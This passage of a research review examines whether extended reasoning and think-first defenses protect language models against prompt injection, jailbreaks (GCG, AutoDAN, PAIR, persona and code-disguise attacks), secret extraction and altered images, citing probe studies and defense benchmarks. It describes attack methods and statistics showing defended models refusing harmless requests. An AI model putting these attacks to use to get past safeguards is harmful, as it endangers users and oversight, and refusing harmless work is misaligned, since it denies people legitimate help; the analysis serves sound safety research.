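| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

McDonald and colleagues point out that reasoning brought a statistically significant improvement on altered images only for FARE and Delta2, the two models with adversarial training. That fits the hypothesis, but these models improved just as much on the original images. The attack lowered FARE's score by 5.5 points with or without reasoning. It didn't lower Delta2's score even when the model answered immediately, so there was no loss for reasoning to reverse. Reasoning made both models better at classifying images in general, which isn't evidence that it countered the attack. The difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and Delta2's of 11 could also easily be due to chance.

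The last experiment used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens per image significantly improved its accuracy on altered images only after McDonald and colleagues gave its image component light adversarial training. This result supports the hypothesis in a real reasoning model, though the images were again stored attacks.

Zaremba and colleagues had limited their own claim in a similar way. A model has to separate instructions from data, have suitable rules, know them and apply them. They argue that longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

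### Reasoning that attackers can read

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the basic experiment on 12 open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding a word that prompted the model to continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

The results resembled those for o1 when only the final answers were judged. On QwQ-32B, longer reasoning reduced the success rate of prompt injections from about 65% to 25%. The success rate of attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions fell from about 40% to 20%. In both tests, the prompt contained explicit rules about what to protect or ignore. Longer reasoning made little difference for harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B complied with about 30% of them at every length.

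These attacks all came from benchmarks, and nobody had fitted them to the models, so the improvements are apparent gains. The flat result for harmful requests is more informative. If longer reasoning automatically disrupted stored attacks, harmful requests should also have succeeded less often, unless they were too plain to disrupt. That exception may well apply, because SORRY-Bench, the benchmark Wu and colleagues used, consists mainly of direct unsafe requests.

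When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself, they found the opposite trend. They counted a failure if forbidden text appeared anywhere in the chain of thought, even if the final answer was safe. For injections against R1-Qwen-14B, failures rose from about 10% at 100 tokens to over 80% at 16,000. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attack attempts. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of being forbidden, regardless of earlier tokens, the chance of at least one forbidden token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Even without such a minimum, adding tokens to visible text can't remove a leak that has already happened.

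Part of this "inverse scaling law" therefore comes from how failure is measured. A model that repeats an injected instruction in order to reject it could count as failing, even though it checked the input correctly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures matter little for most injections, where the attacker wants to change the final output. They matter a great deal when the reasoning reveals a secret, which the attacker needs to see only once, or contains dangerous instructions in full.

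Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk. Wu and colleagues let models call simulated tools while they were still reasoning, so an injection could cause harm before the final answer. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with a limit of 8,000. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

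### Switching thinking on and off

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested four types of attack on nine models and reported that thinking made models easier to jailbreak. On Qwen3-8B, turning thinking on raised GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 9.2% and AutoDAN's from 22.9% to 40.2%. Success rates also rose in most of the other comparisons, though on Qwen3-1.7B the success rate of an attack that uses examples fell from 75.6% to 55.2%.

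The Qwen3 results are the most useful because the same model ran with thinking on and off. Other comparisons used different models. For example, Yang compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG succeeded on 39.0% of requests against the first and 0.2% against the second, but the difference may come from their different training rather than from the thinking. Yang tested the closed models by replaying attacks that had worked on open ones.

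The measurements also have problems. The judges' instructions included a sample answer with its chain of thought, so the judges may have counted harmful text in the reasoning as a success. For all four sizes of Qwen3 without defenses, the AutoDAN rates are nearly identical on AdvBench and HarmBench. Two different sets of requests are very unlikely to produce that by chance, so those results shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

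Yang found refusal phrases in about 80% of the harmful responses and concluded that the models often detected that a request was harmful but answered anyway. This is weak evidence because the list of phrases included "never" and "is not", which are common in ordinary text.

To test a defense in the same study, Yang inserted a sentence at the start of the model's thinking that committed it to first deciding whether the request was safe. AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen3-8B on AdvBench requests fell from 40.2% to 0%. Explicit safety checks appeared in 69% of the Qwen3 models' chains of thought with the sentence and in none without it. Thinking longer is evidently different from checking whether a request is safe, so an experiment that varies only the length of the reasoning may barely change how much the model checks.

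Yang tested the sentence without re-tuning the attacks to it and didn't measure its effect on harmless requests. Yang also didn't test a sham sentence to see whether a different opening would have disrupted the attacks just as well. Much of the near-perfect result could therefore be an artifact of changing the opening, and some could be over-refusal.

### Results from 2026

Newer tests disagree on whether more reasoning makes models safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a text, so that the model had to infer the goal. At the shortest text length, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had a safety ratio of 72% at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. The improvement was larger when the goal took more steps to infer. This is consistent with reasoning uncovering harm that the model would otherwise miss,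 although most of the improvement came from moving from low to medium effort, and some unsafe answers remained.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in GPT-5.6-Terra. Prompt injections succeeded within ten attempts in 48.4% of cases at low effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high. The researchers had fitted the attacks at medium effort only. If a mismatch in effort had weakened the attacks, they should have done worse at low effort than at medium, but they did slightly better. The small decline in success with effort may therefore be real, but attacks fitted at high effort could remove the small advantage of high effort.

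VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 seems to point the other way. With thinking on, an adaptive attacker hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With thinking off, the rate was zero in all 129 test environments. It is unclear whether that zero was measured with safeguards. If it was, the difference is only half a percentage point, but otherwise thinking made the agent far more vulnerable.

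### When the gain survives, and the missing comparison

The case that extra reasoning still helps against attacks fitted to the model is strongest when the task has an explicit rule, the model reads the input correctly, and the attacker can't cut the hidden reasoning short. In the o1 experiments on math problems, the benefit survived two kinds of fitted attack. For harmful requests, the human test suggests that a modest benefit remains, while the test with an adaptive attacking model showed almost none. For altered images, nobody has shown that a reasoning model keeps its benefit when the attacker fits the images to that model.

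No test has yet repeated the same search at each level of effort, on realistic harmful requests with a trustworthy judge. If low effort takes the place of no defense, the retained gain is S(low, a_low) − S(high, a_high), where a_low is the best attack found at low effort and a_high is the best attack known after the search has also run at high effort. Both searches need the same number of queries, even though each query takes longer at high effort. Yin and colleagues used one trained attacker throughout, and Wu and colleagues used fixed benchmarks, so neither study supplies a_high. The human test comes closest, but it has only 20 successes per level.

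Even this test wouldn't show that checking causes the gain. That would take a sham control, as with think-first wrappers. An open model would reason for the same number of tokens about something other than its safety rules, and the attacker would re-tune the attack to this setup.

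## Measurements inside the model

Tests of wrappers and reasoning length compare a model's inputs with its outputs. With open models, researchers can also measure internal states and look for the point at which refusal or compliance becomes settled. If a think-first defense works through deliberation, that point should come during the reasoning, and the reasoning should sometimes change the outcome for the better.

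### What a linear probe can show

For every token it processes, a language model computes an internal state h, a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from h, such as whether the model will refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples with known outcomes, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Researchers then score the probe on examples not used in training.

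Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the prompt detectors. Here it is the probability that a random refusal gets a higher score than a random compliance, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy requires a cutoff above which the probe predicts refusal. It is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliances that the probe classifies correctly. If a model refuses 90% of requests, a probe that always predicts refusal has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

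A high score shows that h contains information about the outcome, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behavior changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) removed one direction from the internal states of chat models, which then refused fewer harmful requests. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning. Pushing the state along the direction they had found reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

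A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the outcome. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes on a model's states just before it mentioned a wrong candidate answer. The first predicted which candidate the model was about to name and was right 96.6% of the time. The second predicted the model's final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. A successful probe may therefore be detecting the next few words instead of a decision. The result is not a general rule, because on another model and task the final answer was easier to predict than the next mention.

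### Refusal at the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied probes to four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly disguised jailbreaks from an existing collection, and 2,885 harmless prompts, mostly chosen because they look harmful. For the probes, they added 3,865 more harmless prompts. They used a vote of four classifiers to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

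The probe used only the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. For harmful and harmless prompts combined, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, while a probe that used only the text of the first token scored 0.50 to 0.60. The outcome is therefore largely predictable before the model has written anything a reader could interpret.

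The comparison with text is a weak control, though. If a model opens nearly all its reasoning with the same word, that word can't predict anything, but the model's internal state at that word may already encode the next sentence. The probe could be detecting that sentence, much as the first probe of Han and colleagues detected the next name.

Ri and colleagues also put probes at 20 positions within the prompt. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end, as we would expect if it reflected an assessment of the whole request. They then measured how far apart the refusals and compliances were at each position t of the reasoning:

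J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / V(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average states for refusals and compliances, and V is the variance within the two groups. J was high at the start, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. Five more models, one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The states in the middle also vary with the subject of the text, which could explain the dip even if models don't reconsider halfway through.

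### Resampling the reasoning

To see how firmly the reasoning fixes the outcome, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each shortened chain, or prefix. If q is the share of those answers that refuse,

continuation variance = the average over prefixes of 4q(1 − q)

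The value for one prefix is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. If 95% of the answers are refusals, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. With eight answers per prefix, a model equally likely to refuse or not would average 0.875 instead of 1, because small samples understate variation. The values for all four models were below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning and fell further with longer prefixes.

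An average of 0.19 could mean that each prefix leads to one outcome 95% of the time, or that about a fifth of prefixes are evenly split between two outcomes and each of the rest always leads to the same one. The difference matters to a developer because more reasoning is most likely to help with the evenly split prefixes.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. Their description suggests that the model had to answer directly from the shortened reasoning. If so, this measure alone doesn't establish their conclusion, because it shows how much answers from the same prefix agree with each other, not whether they agree with answers from a longer prefix. A chain with a refusal rate of 5% after a fifth of its length and 95% at the end would score 0.19 at both points, even though the outcome had reversed.

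Comparing answers with thinking on and off gives better evidence. With 32 answers per prompt in each mode, thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply with more of both, while GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, tended to refuse more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

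### Deliberation that changes nothing

Chains of thought often look like deliberation, leaning toward refusal, then toward compliance, and perhaps back again. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings affect the final answer. Three large language models labeled every sentence in 2,000 chains of thought as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the chains, depending on the model, contained at least one swing. For each swing, the researchers cut the chain just before and just after it, sampled 100 final answers from each version, and compared the refusal rates.

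About 74% of swings occurred when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, and Ri and colleagues call these swings performative. The swings that did have a significant effect moved the outcome in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time, so the reasoning can influence the answer but usually does not.

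The label "performative" is too broad. It would also apply when a model considers an innocent reading of a request and correctly rejects it, because that produces a swing with no effect on the outcome. Small effects also go unnoticed, because with 100 answers on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant.

### Evidence that the reasoning matters

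In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used a similar method and reached a more favorable view of reasoning. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each complete chain, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied. The table shows the average standard deviation of those scores.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and same reasoning |
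|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

If the prompt alone determined the outcome, holding the reasoning fixed should not change the standard deviation of the answers. However, part of the fall comes from splitting the answers into small groups, and would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. For example, if one of 25 answers complies fully and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is 0.196. In groups of five, it is 0.4 for one group and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. This could explain the modest fall for Qwen3-8B, but not the 15-fold fall for GPT-OSS-20B. Each model also had prompts for which some chains of reasoning consistently led to refusal and others to compliance.

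On a sample of such prompts, the first sentence from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B often determined whether it would refuse or comply. In one case, an opening that described someone else asking for help led to refusal in all 15 continuations. A nearly identical opening, in which the model itself was trying to work out the answer, led to almost full compliance. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

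The two studies can be reconciled. For most prompts, the outcome barely varies, and for some of the others, it depends on which chain of thought the model happens to produce. The first fifth of the reasoning includes the opening sentence, so if the outcome varies little across continuations from that point, the opening may already have decided it. But an outcome that depends on a small difference in phrasing is hardly evidence of careful checking.

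A signal can also be present during a model's reasoning without producing a refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in several poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning and fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. They interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses. But all the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and all the normal answers from a general chat collection, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful requests instead of an intention to refuse. Stronger evidence comes from their intervention, in which switching off a small set of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) lowered attack success in such models to below 10%.

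### Two ways to refuse more

If defenses don't lower attack success by making models deliberate, they must do so in another way. A hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests illustrates two possibilities.

| System (invented figures) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Attack success (% of harmful requests) | Difference in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
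| General shift toward refusal | 70 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Better discrimination | 70 | 5 | 30 | 65 |

Both defenses halve attack success. The first makes the model refuse 30 more harmful requests and 30 more harmless ones, while the second adds refusals only for harmful requests.

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, measured these two effects in models that accept images and text. They asked each model whether it would comply with or refuse a request, and took the probability of the answer "refuse" as p. For each set of requests, harmful or harmless, they calculated

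mean shift = average p with the defense − average p without it

They also measured how far each defense moved apart the distributions of p for harmful and harmless requests. Safety reminders in the system prompt and safety training mostly raised p for both kinds of request, which they call a safety shift. Rewriting the request, for example by first stating its intention, mostly moved the two distributions apart, which they call harmfulness discrimination. Random noise had little of either effect. They report the same patterns in a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B.

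Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety dataset that emphasizes refusals, produced the clearest case of a general shift. The resulting model blocked 100% of harmful requests on one benchmark but answered only 9% of harmless ones. When ordinary instructions were added to the training data, the model answered 43% of harmless requests and still blocked 97% of harmful ones.

For milder defenses, the classification as shift or discrimination depends on p, which is an imperfect measure of behavior. Across defenses, the rate of blocked harmful requests implied by p had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the rate in actual answers. On a second benchmark, undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 14% of harmful and 3% of harmless requests. Adding example conversations to the system prompt, supposedly a shift defense, changed these rates to 37% and 5%. Stating the intention first, supposedly a discrimination defense,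 changed them to 20% and 1%. The example conversations therefore separated harmful from harmless requests better in actual answers. The distinction between shift and discrimination is useful, but testers should base it on a model's actual answers rather than its predictions about itself.

### Nine published defenses

Ri and colleagues measured both kinds of refusal for nine defenses meant to improve safety reasoning. Three work while the model runs. SafePath starts the reasoning with a five-word reminder to think about safety first, SafeRemind inserts reminders later, and PSR regularly pauses generation to check whether the text so far is harmful. The other six train the model. STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-ACT use prepared examples of safety reasoning, ThinkSafe uses examples the model generated itself, and RAPO and STAIR add reinforcement learning or training on preferred answers.

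The table shows attack success per attempt on harmful prompts (ASR) and the share of harmless prompts refused (ORR), both in percent.

| Defense | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Qwen3-8B, ORR | Phi-4, ASR | Phi-4, ORR | GPT-OSS-20B, ASR | GPT-OSS-20B, ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 6.0 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 44.9 |
| PSR | 86.9 | 6.1 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 29.8 | 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 | 11.0 | 33.3 | 70.4 | 21.3 | 49.2 |
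| SafePath | 68.2 | 13.5 | 31.9 | 71.9 | 22.5 | 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 71.7 | 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 | 28.0 | 52.7 | 33.5 | 71.0 | 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 | 37.8 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 | 35.0 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 38.8 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

Over-refusal rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and defense, including all nine on Olmo. No defense reduced both attack success and over-refusal on any model. On Olmo, the three defenses that work while the model runs cut attack success from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%.

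SafePath resembles the opening sentence that Yang tested without harmless requests, and its results show why a test needs them. With SafePath, Phi-4 refused 68.1% of harmful prompts and 71.9% of harmless ones. The other two defenses of this kind also made it refuse harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. Attack success had fallen by about 15 points, but the model no longer refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. The prompts exaggerate the problem because the harmless ones look dangerous and many of the harmful ones look innocent, so over-refusal would be much lower in ordinary use.

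Ri and colleagues' inference that the defenses only move models along a trade-off between the two kinds of error is too strong for some of the training methods. On Qwen3-8B, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was 7 points without a defense and 30 points with RAPO. A shift alone can widen the difference when a model starts out refusing almost nothing. But if the model's tendency to refuse followed bell curves of equal width for the two sets of prompts, a shift alone could widen the difference to at most about 17 points, so RAPO probably also made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On Olmo, RAPO widened the difference from 8 points to 32.

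The improvement didn't carry over to the other models. With RAPO, both Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. This may be partly because Ri and colleagues had to adapt the method to those models' output formats. STAR-1 and SafeKey made GPT-OSS-20B far more compliant with both kinds of prompt, perhaps because training on outside examples weakened its existing safety training.

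None of the defenses consistently made the reasoning more deliberative. With the three that work while the model runs, chains of thought usually contained fewer swings overall and fewer that mattered. On Olmo, each of the three cut both counts by more than 60%. A reminder at the start to be careful apparently settles the outcome more often than it prompts deliberation.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

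*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent harmfulness and the tendency to refuse along different internal directions. Pushing a model's internal state along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing the state along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. According to a summary of this work on the forum LessWrong, a model may also refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless. These findings could explain over-refusal, since a defense that strengthens only the refusal signal would increase refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

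In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a defense on this distinction. They first measured both signals under three jailbreaks. A persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, PAIR did the reverse, and an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both. Signs of harm reappeared while the model was writing the harmful answer, most strongly for the first two attacks, but too late to stop it. HARC trains the model to activate both signals together on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, both when it reads the prompt and when it writes the answer.

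HARC cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, with less over-refusal than the original models. None of the nine reasoning defenses achieved both, although the models and tests were different. Chua and colleagues tested only black-box attacks. A white-box attacker could search for prompts that lower both signals, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield's scores.

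### What an early decision means

The main objection to the pessimistic reading of these results is that easy prompts don't need deliberation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from two large reasoning models answering multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions and the written reasoning progressed more closely together, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer. Changes of mind in the text occurred mostly in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

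However, easy prompts can't explain all the safety results. If models settled early because the right response was obvious, they should usually have been right, but Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts because the stronger models refused nearly all the harmful requests in several standard collections.

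The results may also not apply to the largest models, because all four models tested were small enough for researchers to run themselves, and a larger model might reason better about difficult requests. The evidence on size is mixed. Boppana and colleagues found that in the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest models' answers to recall questions were the easiest to predict at the start of the reasoning, so larger models may settle some safety questions earlier. It is unknown whether they also reconsider more when a request is truly ambiguous.

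An early decision can still be a real judgment of harm. By the first token of its reasoning, a model has processed the whole request through all its layers, much as a separate classifier does when it screens a prompt. The first-token results therefore count against the claim that visible deliberation produces the refusal, but not against the claim that the model recognizes harm. Testing whether it recognizes harm requires intervening on the harmfulness signal and comparing refusals on matched harmful and harmless requests.

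The harmful prompts were stored attacks that nobody had fitted to these four models, so the results don't measure how much protection any of the nine defenses would retain against attacks that were. An attacker with access to the weights could try to shift the state at the first token directly. If such attacks succeeded equally often with thinking on and off, the reasoning would add no protection. A lower success rate with thinking on would suggest that later reasoning can correct a bad start.
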